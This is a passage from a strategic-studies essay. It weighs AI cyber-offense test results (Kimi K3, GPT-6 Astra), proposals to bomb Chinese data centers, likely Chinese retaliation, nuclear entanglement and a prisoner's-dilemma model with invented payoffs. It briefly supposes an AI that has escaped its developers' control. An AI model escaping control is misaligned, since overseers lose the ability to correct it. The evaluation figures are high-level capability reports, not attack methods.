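The joint test of Kimi K3 offers some support for this. CAISI gave models 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser and asked them to develop working attacks. The most serious result was an attack that could run any code the attacker chose. The best American models, tested with their safeguards switched off, achieved this for an average of 20 vulnerabilities, and Kimi K3 for none. Kimi K3 was much closer to them on The Last Ones, so an average lag of a few months may hide a wider gap in the skills that matter most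 against well-defended targets. Epoch AI also found that the April version of Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing such attacks, although earlier tests had been too easy to show the difference.

The gap may have widened since. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on current software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, and found new vulnerabilities in a widely used database, a browser and a phone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said it would initially give only a group of testers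 access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

A government might keep an even stronger model at two or three guarded sites to prevent theft. If only that model could break into a rival's best-defended networks, destroying those sites would bring r for such operations close to zero. The data centers would then be part of the retaliatory force, much like a missile base.

However, the government could avoid this by also putting copies of the model on servers at military bases, if it accepted more risk of theft. As with Mistral Large 4, each copy would need only a small fraction of a training cluster to run.

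Astra's results also show limits that matter for retaliation. It solved none of Irregular's hardest challenges and did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It scored 52 percent on evading detection, barely above its predecessor's 51. And a unit that already has access to a power company's network can use that access without Astra. So even if the argument about large models is right, it applies mainly to the second and later waves.

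If open models stay four to seven months behind the leading models, one should have matched Mythos Preview at developing attacks between August and November 2026, and one should match Astra between January and April 2027. Kimi K3 had not matched the leading models in July, and as of late November AISI had listed no newer results from its simulated networks. If open models miss these dates by a wide margin, the case for treating a few data centers as retaliatory forces will be stronger.

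A more direct test would give an open model ten or a hundred times the token budget of a leading closed model and have both attack the same defended network. If the open model succeeded at the larger budget, a unit that lost the better model could compensate with more servers, and the table above would show roughly how many. If it kept failing, extra servers would not help. AISI is adding active defenses to its simulations, which would make such a comparison more informative.

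Real campaigns could provide better evidence than either test. When a company closes a group's accounts, investigators could compare the pace and success of the group's intrusions before and after. If the group carried on almost unchanged with an open model, that would show that the best models were not essential. Anthropic did not report what GTG-1002 did after losing its accounts.

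## An American strike on Chinese data centers

The United States and China hold most of the world's AI compute. In the late summer of 2026, Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggested that American officials work out when they might want to bomb Chinese data centers. Stokes had been a national security aide in the Obama administration. His suggestion drew a furious response in China, where one well-known commentator listed the American targets that Chinese missiles should hit in return.

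### What Stokes proposed

*Superpowers and AGI*, Stokes's CNAS report of August 27, 2026, makes nine recommendations, none of them for an attack. One is that the government run a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Officials would act out an imagined crisis to learn what they would need to know and decide in a real one. The report also recommends opening diplomatic channels with China on AI, and preparing to steal or reverse engineer China's AGI if China gets it first.

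He does, however, discuss force as an option. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as writing that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and that missiles and bombs would be the final and most dangerous option. According to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, he added that bombing would cross a threshold the two countries had never crossed.

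Stokes went a little further at an online event on September 3. He said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions, according to Chinese Press, a Chinese-language newspaper in Canada. Several headlines misrepresented this call to prepare for a decision as a call to bomb, as did *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents.

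Some coverage was also imprecise about the kind of attack he had in mind. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attributed the idea of a "preemptive strike" to the report. An attack before China had AGI would instead be a preventive denial strike. TechRadar took Iran's strikes on Amazon as evidence that bombing data centers works, repeating the unsupported claim that the strikes had taken American warfighting capabilities offline.

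### What the United States would gain

Stokes's own analysis gives reasons to doubt that the benefit, B, would be large. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because its owner would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at an acceptable cost. He also thinks China's AI community cares less about AGI than Silicon Valley does, and may never make it the main goal. If he is right on both points, an American president who ordered a strike would risk war to stop a project that China might not be pursuing and that might not make China dominant.

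A strike would also be hard to time. Before China has AGI, a strike might delay its development by roughly one to five years, on the estimates discussed earlier, but the evidence that China was close would be at its weakest. Stokes himself notes that AGI might not emerge at a single, observable moment. After China has AGI, the evidence would be better, but engineers could already have copied the model to servers unknown to American planners.

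Stealing the model would avoid some of these problems. China would keep its AGI, but the United States could gain a similar capability without destroying anything, and China might not notice for months. Theft would not help against an AI that China was already using as a weapon or one that had escaped its developers' control. But in an ordinary race between two governments, it offers much of the benefit of a strike with a far smaller chance of retaliation.

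### How Chinese commentators responded

Global Times called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and noted that both countries have nuclear weapons. It warned that the global digital order would collapse once governments could label any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat. Chinese Press acknowledged that a think tank's report is not a government decision, but said that discussing such strikes openly would damage relations.

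American critics were also alarmed. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a nonprofit in Washington, warned of a shooting war between two nuclear-armed powers. He thought it extremely reckless to strike data centers over how China might or might not use them in the future.

The most specific threat came from Hu Xijin, a retired editor of Global Times with a large online following. Writing as a private citizen on September 4, he said China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war and first hit American bases and American-owned data centers in the Asia-Pacific region, then targets in the United States. He suggested putting conventional warheads on intercontinental missiles, which he said cost only a few hundred million yuan each.

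Hu's reasoning resembles the decision rule. He feared that Washington might attack if it thought it could destroy the data centers without a military reply, so he wanted to raise the American estimate of q, the chance of retaliation. He also urged China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads ready for use as soon as possible, and hoped it would build them faster than the Pentagon predicts. According to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, he argued that firmness and preparation would make a war less likely.

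Hu does not speak for the government, and he noted that neither country's officials discuss such a showdown in public. His article is therefore weak evidence of what China would do. But a Chinese leader who wanted to respond mildly would face a public that had read arguments like his.

### What China would still have

Dir.bg complained that Stokes's report does not consider how China would probably respond to bombing, but Hu quotes Stokes as admitting that such a strike could lead to full-scale war between the two countries. American government estimates give a good idea of what China would fight with in such a war.

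The Pentagon's 2025 report on China's military estimated that China's stockpile remained in the low 600s of nuclear warheads through 2024 and would exceed 1,000 by 2030. The 2024 edition gave the following estimates for land-based missiles.

| Type of missile | Missiles | Launchers | American territory or bases in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental ballistic | 400 | 550 | The continental United States |
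| Intermediate-range ballistic | 500 | 250 | Guam |
| Medium-range ballistic | 1,300 | 300 | Japan |
| Ground-launched cruise | 400 | 150 | Japan |

Intercontinental launchers outnumber missiles because China had not filled all its new silos. The table leaves out aircraft, ships, and about 900 short-range missiles, which mainly threaten Taiwan. It also leaves out China's six ballistic-missile submarines, each of which can carry 12 missiles.

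A strike on data centers would destroy none of these weapons. It might hamper attacks on aircraft carriers if Chinese planners used centrally hosted AI to find them, but it would have little effect on attacks on fixed targets such as Kadena Air Base in Okinawa or Andersen Air Force Base on Guam.

China's cyber units would also survive, along with any access to American infrastructure of the kind Volt Typhoon had prepared. Andrew Lohn (2026) testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China's leaders seem to view hacking as one of many tools for acquiring American technology. If China lost its training clusters, it would have a strong reason to steal a finished American model. It might need only a small share of its surviving chips to run the model, so the theft could undo part of the strike's effect.

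China's last major means of retaliation is its control over materials. According to the U.S. Geological Survey, China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in advanced radars. It also refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, which go into the magnets in motors and guided weapons. China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce. When it began to require export licenses for several rare earths in April 2025, some foreign carmakers had to halt production within weeks.

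### The day after

China's means of retaliation would take effect at different speeds. Cyber units could disrupt American ports or power companies within hours, if they still had access. Missile units could attack Guam and Okinawa on the first day. A ban on mineral exports would take longer to hurt American manufacturers. If they held three months' supply and could replace 40 percent of what they had bought from China, the stock would last 3 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or five months.

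Losing AI compute would also take time to weaken China's armed forces, so the United States would first have to withstand Chinese missiles, cyberattacks and perhaps a shortage of minerals.

Of these options, the obvious choice for China's leaders might be retaliation in kind. Ukraine's attacks on Russian data centers in October showed how clear the reason for such a reply is. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the retired Air Force general David Deptula had urged Americans to recognize data centers as an essential part of the Pentagon's arsenal. A Chinese government lawyer could also quote this in defense of the retaliation, to argue that data centers are military targets.

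But China would struggle to retaliate in kind with missiles. The American-owned data centers within easy reach are in countries such as Japan, Singapore and Australia. Attacking them would kill people in states that had not bombed China, and could bring some of those states into the war. The largest American sites are deep inside the United States, and only intercontinental weapons can reach them from Chinese territory.

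Hu's proposed conventional missile would need to be very accurate. The data center at New Carlisle, Indiana, has an estimated 585,000 square feet of floor. If that were a single round building, its radius, R, would be about 131 meters. For a missile aimed at the center, the chance of a hit is

1 − 0.5^((R ÷ E)²),

where E is the distance from the aiming point within which half of such missiles land. If E is 150 meters (an invented figure), the chance is about 41 percent. If E is 300 meters, it is about 12 percent. Even a hit would destroy only part of the site. The Pentagon has written that China may be exploring conventional missiles of this range, without claiming that China has them in service.

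A worse problem is that American radar could not tell whether an incoming intercontinental missile carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead. The president would have perhaps half an hour to decide whether to believe a Chinese assurance that it was conventional. Hu presents the weapon as an affordable way to make a point, but it may be the option most likely to turn a conventional war nuclear.

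### Why China might answer in another domain

Cross-domain deterrence is the use of one kind of threat to prevent another kind of action. Jon Lindsay and Erik Gartzke, political scientists who edited *Cross-Domain Deterrence* (2019), argue that the choice of means affects what a threat communicates as well as how much damage it can do. A state with several kinds of power can respond where it is strong and may be able to avoid fighting where it is weak. But its opponent may have more trouble judging whether the response is proportionate.

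China could retaliate with a missile attack on the air bases used in the strike, which would draw on one of its strengths and hit an undeniably military target. The threat would be believable because China has spent decades building missiles for such an attack. But the attack would probably kill Americans, and bases in Japan are on the territory of an American ally. China might limit the damage by giving warning, as Iran did before it fired at Al Udeid in June 2025. That exchange ended within two days, but China would have far more means of continuing to fight than Iran did.

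China could use cyberattacks against the cooling or power supply of American data centers, and these would be easier to keep below the level of open war. But cyberattacks make poor threats. Gartzke and Lindsay explained in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017) that a state that reveals how it would break into a network gives the owner a chance to keep it out. A government can display its missiles, by contrast, without making them less useful. China's cyber units may therefore add more to C, the harm the United States would suffer, than to the harm American leaders expect when they decide to strike.

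Export controls are the easiest form of retaliation to limit, because China can issue licenses again when it wants to stop. They are also highly credible, since China has used them before over much smaller disputes. But China's leaders might find them inadequate after missiles had hit Hebei or Inner Mongolia, because a government that had told its people the country was strong could hardly respond to an air raid with export controls alone.

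China would therefore probably combine these means. Export controls and cyberattacks carry less risk, and a limited attack on a base would show that China was willing to use force. China seems less likely to attack data centers in the United States as a first response, except by hacking. This judgment depends on how many people the American strike killed and whether Chinese leaders expected another strike. If they did, they would have less reason to hold back.

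### When a denial strike looks like a disarming one

Chinese leaders might also fear that the Americans were really targeting their nuclear forces. *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), by James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, describes how this could happen. To win a conventional battle, an attacker might destroy a warning or communication system that also serves the victim's nuclear forces, and the victim might think the attacker was preparing a nuclear strike. The victim might then threaten or use nuclear weapons while it still could.

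Caitlin Talmadge had reached a related conclusion about a conventional war between the United States and China in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017). She argued that American attacks on China's submarines, missiles and command systems would threaten much of its nuclear arsenal, but not all. Chinese leaders' beliefs about American intentions would matter even more than the physical damage. If deterrence had just failed, they might reasonably suspect that the United States meant to disarm them, and might consider limited nuclear use despite their policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

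A strike on data centers could raise the same suspicion. No commercial data center in China is publicly known to support nuclear command, and nuclear forces generally have dedicated communications. But data centers use power grids and fiber-optic cables that may also serve a radar station or a headquarters. To reach inland sites with aircraft, the United States might also have to destroy air defenses that protect both data centers and missile bases.

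Geography makes this worse. China has built a large group of data centers at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In 2021 American analysts found a new field of missile silos in satellite images of the same region, roughly 300 kilometers to the west. Chinese officers watching American weapons fly toward Horinger would have only minutes to decide whether the silos were the real target. The Pentagon believes China is moving toward a launch-on-warning posture, in which it could fire its missiles before incoming weapons landed.

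A shared power supply could mislead Chinese officials about the purpose of an American attack. Suppose, hypothetically, that they initially see a 5 percent chance that the attack is the start of a disarming strike, which they think would black out a certain warning radar nine times in ten. If the radar has its own power, a strike aimed only at data centers would black it out one time in ten. Seeing the radar still working, the officials can lower their estimate to about 0.6 percent. But if the radar shares a grid with the data centers, a strike aimed only at the data centers would black it out six times in ten. The officials may well see it go dark, which would raise their estimate to about 7 percent even though the Americans were not targeting the radar.

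Small changes in this fear can outweigh the other factors in the attacker's calculation. The next table splits q × C among four possible responses, using invented probabilities and harms.

| China's most severe response | Chance | Harm to the United States | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls and cyberattacks | 40% | 20 | 8 |
| Missiles fired at Pacific bases | 45% | 100 | 45 |
| Conventional attack on the American homeland | 14% | 300 | 42 |
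| Nuclear attack | 1% | 10,000 | 100 |

The total expected harm is 195 units, more than half of it from the 1 percent chance of nuclear war. If losing its data centers made China's missile attacks on Pacific bases a tenth less damaging, the expected harm would fall by only 4.5 units. If entanglement instead raised the chance of a nuclear attack from 1 to 3 percent, with the added probability taken from the mildest response, the expected harm would double to about 395. An American planner should therefore give much more weight to what the strike might accidentally threaten than to any disarming effect.

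Separating civilian from military computing would reduce that danger. The collection by Kreps and colleagues includes the idea of an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian uses, because its contributors think traditional arms control suits AGI poorly. But a rival could then attack the civilian sites with less fear of nuclear escalation, so a government that wanted to protect its data centers might prefer some entanglement.

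### AI in nuclear command, and confidence in the forces

Both governments say people will stay in charge of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. General Anthony Cotton, who then led U.S. Strategic Command, said that year that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions. In March 2026, a Chinese defense ministry spokesman said all relevant weapon systems must remain under human control, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*.

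These statements would still allow a human to make the final decision while relying on AI to sort satellite images, judge whether an attack is under way and suggest responses. If that software ran in a data center, a denial strike could leave the people in charge unable to tell what was happening, even if it hit no weapons. Neither government has disclosed enough about its systems for outsiders to rule this out, although a cautious military would have good reason to keep such software on its own protected computers.

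A strike could also change how China uses AI. Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argued in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that countries are more likely to use risky forms of automation when they fear losing their second-strike capability. A government can wait to confirm a warning if it is confident that its submarines and mobile missiles will survive, but if it doubts this, it may want machines to detect an attack and respond faster than people can.

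On this view, stability depends on whether leaders trust their retaliatory forces, and data centers matter mainly because they affect that trust. China might trust its forces less if American AI became good enough to find its missiles, or if an American strike convinced Beijing that Washington was willing to attack targets deep inside China. A strike could do this even if it left every Chinese missile untouched. Beijing might respond by building more warheads, as Hu wants, which would make its forces harder to disarm. Or it might keep more warheads ready to launch, which would raise the risk of a launch by mistake.

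### A game of mutual sabotage

Some of these pressures appear in Philip Root's 2026 paper for RAND, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, which models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. In the model, mutual cooperation would produce the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is for both countries to sabotage each other.

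He then added AGI "wonder weapons", repeated rounds of play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and each addition made the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated play is a little surprising, because in many games the prospect of later punishment makes cooperation easier. The result was more hopeful when he added the accumulating risks that AI poses to both countries, such as misuse or loss of control, because these could give the two governments a reason to cooperate on preventing the spread of dangerous AI.

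A one-round prisoner's dilemma is a poor description of two states whose missiles would survive an attack on their data centers, because each player moves once and neither can respond to the other's move. Some invented payoffs show how much leaving out retaliation matters. Each country gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. A country that sabotages alone gets 4, and its victim gets 0. Now suppose that any country that commits sabotage also expects to lose L units to cross-domain retaliation.

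| | Rival cooperates | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Sabotage, with no retaliation (L = 0) | 4 | 1 |
| Sabotage, with some retaliation (L = 2) | 2 | −1 |

Without retaliation, each side does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does. Once the loss from retaliation, L, is greater than 1, each side does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, and the dilemma disappears. Wonder weapons could bring it back. If being the only side to sabotage were worth 20 because it kept the rival from getting such a weapon, L would have to exceed 17 to deter sabotage. And if a wonder weapon could block retaliation, L would fall toward zero when the temptation to sabotage was greatest.

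The size of L between the United States and China depends on what each expects the other to do with its remaining forces. The exercise Stokes recommends could explore this if the team playing China controlled China's missiles, cyber units and mineral exports, and the American team did not know in advance which of these China would use.
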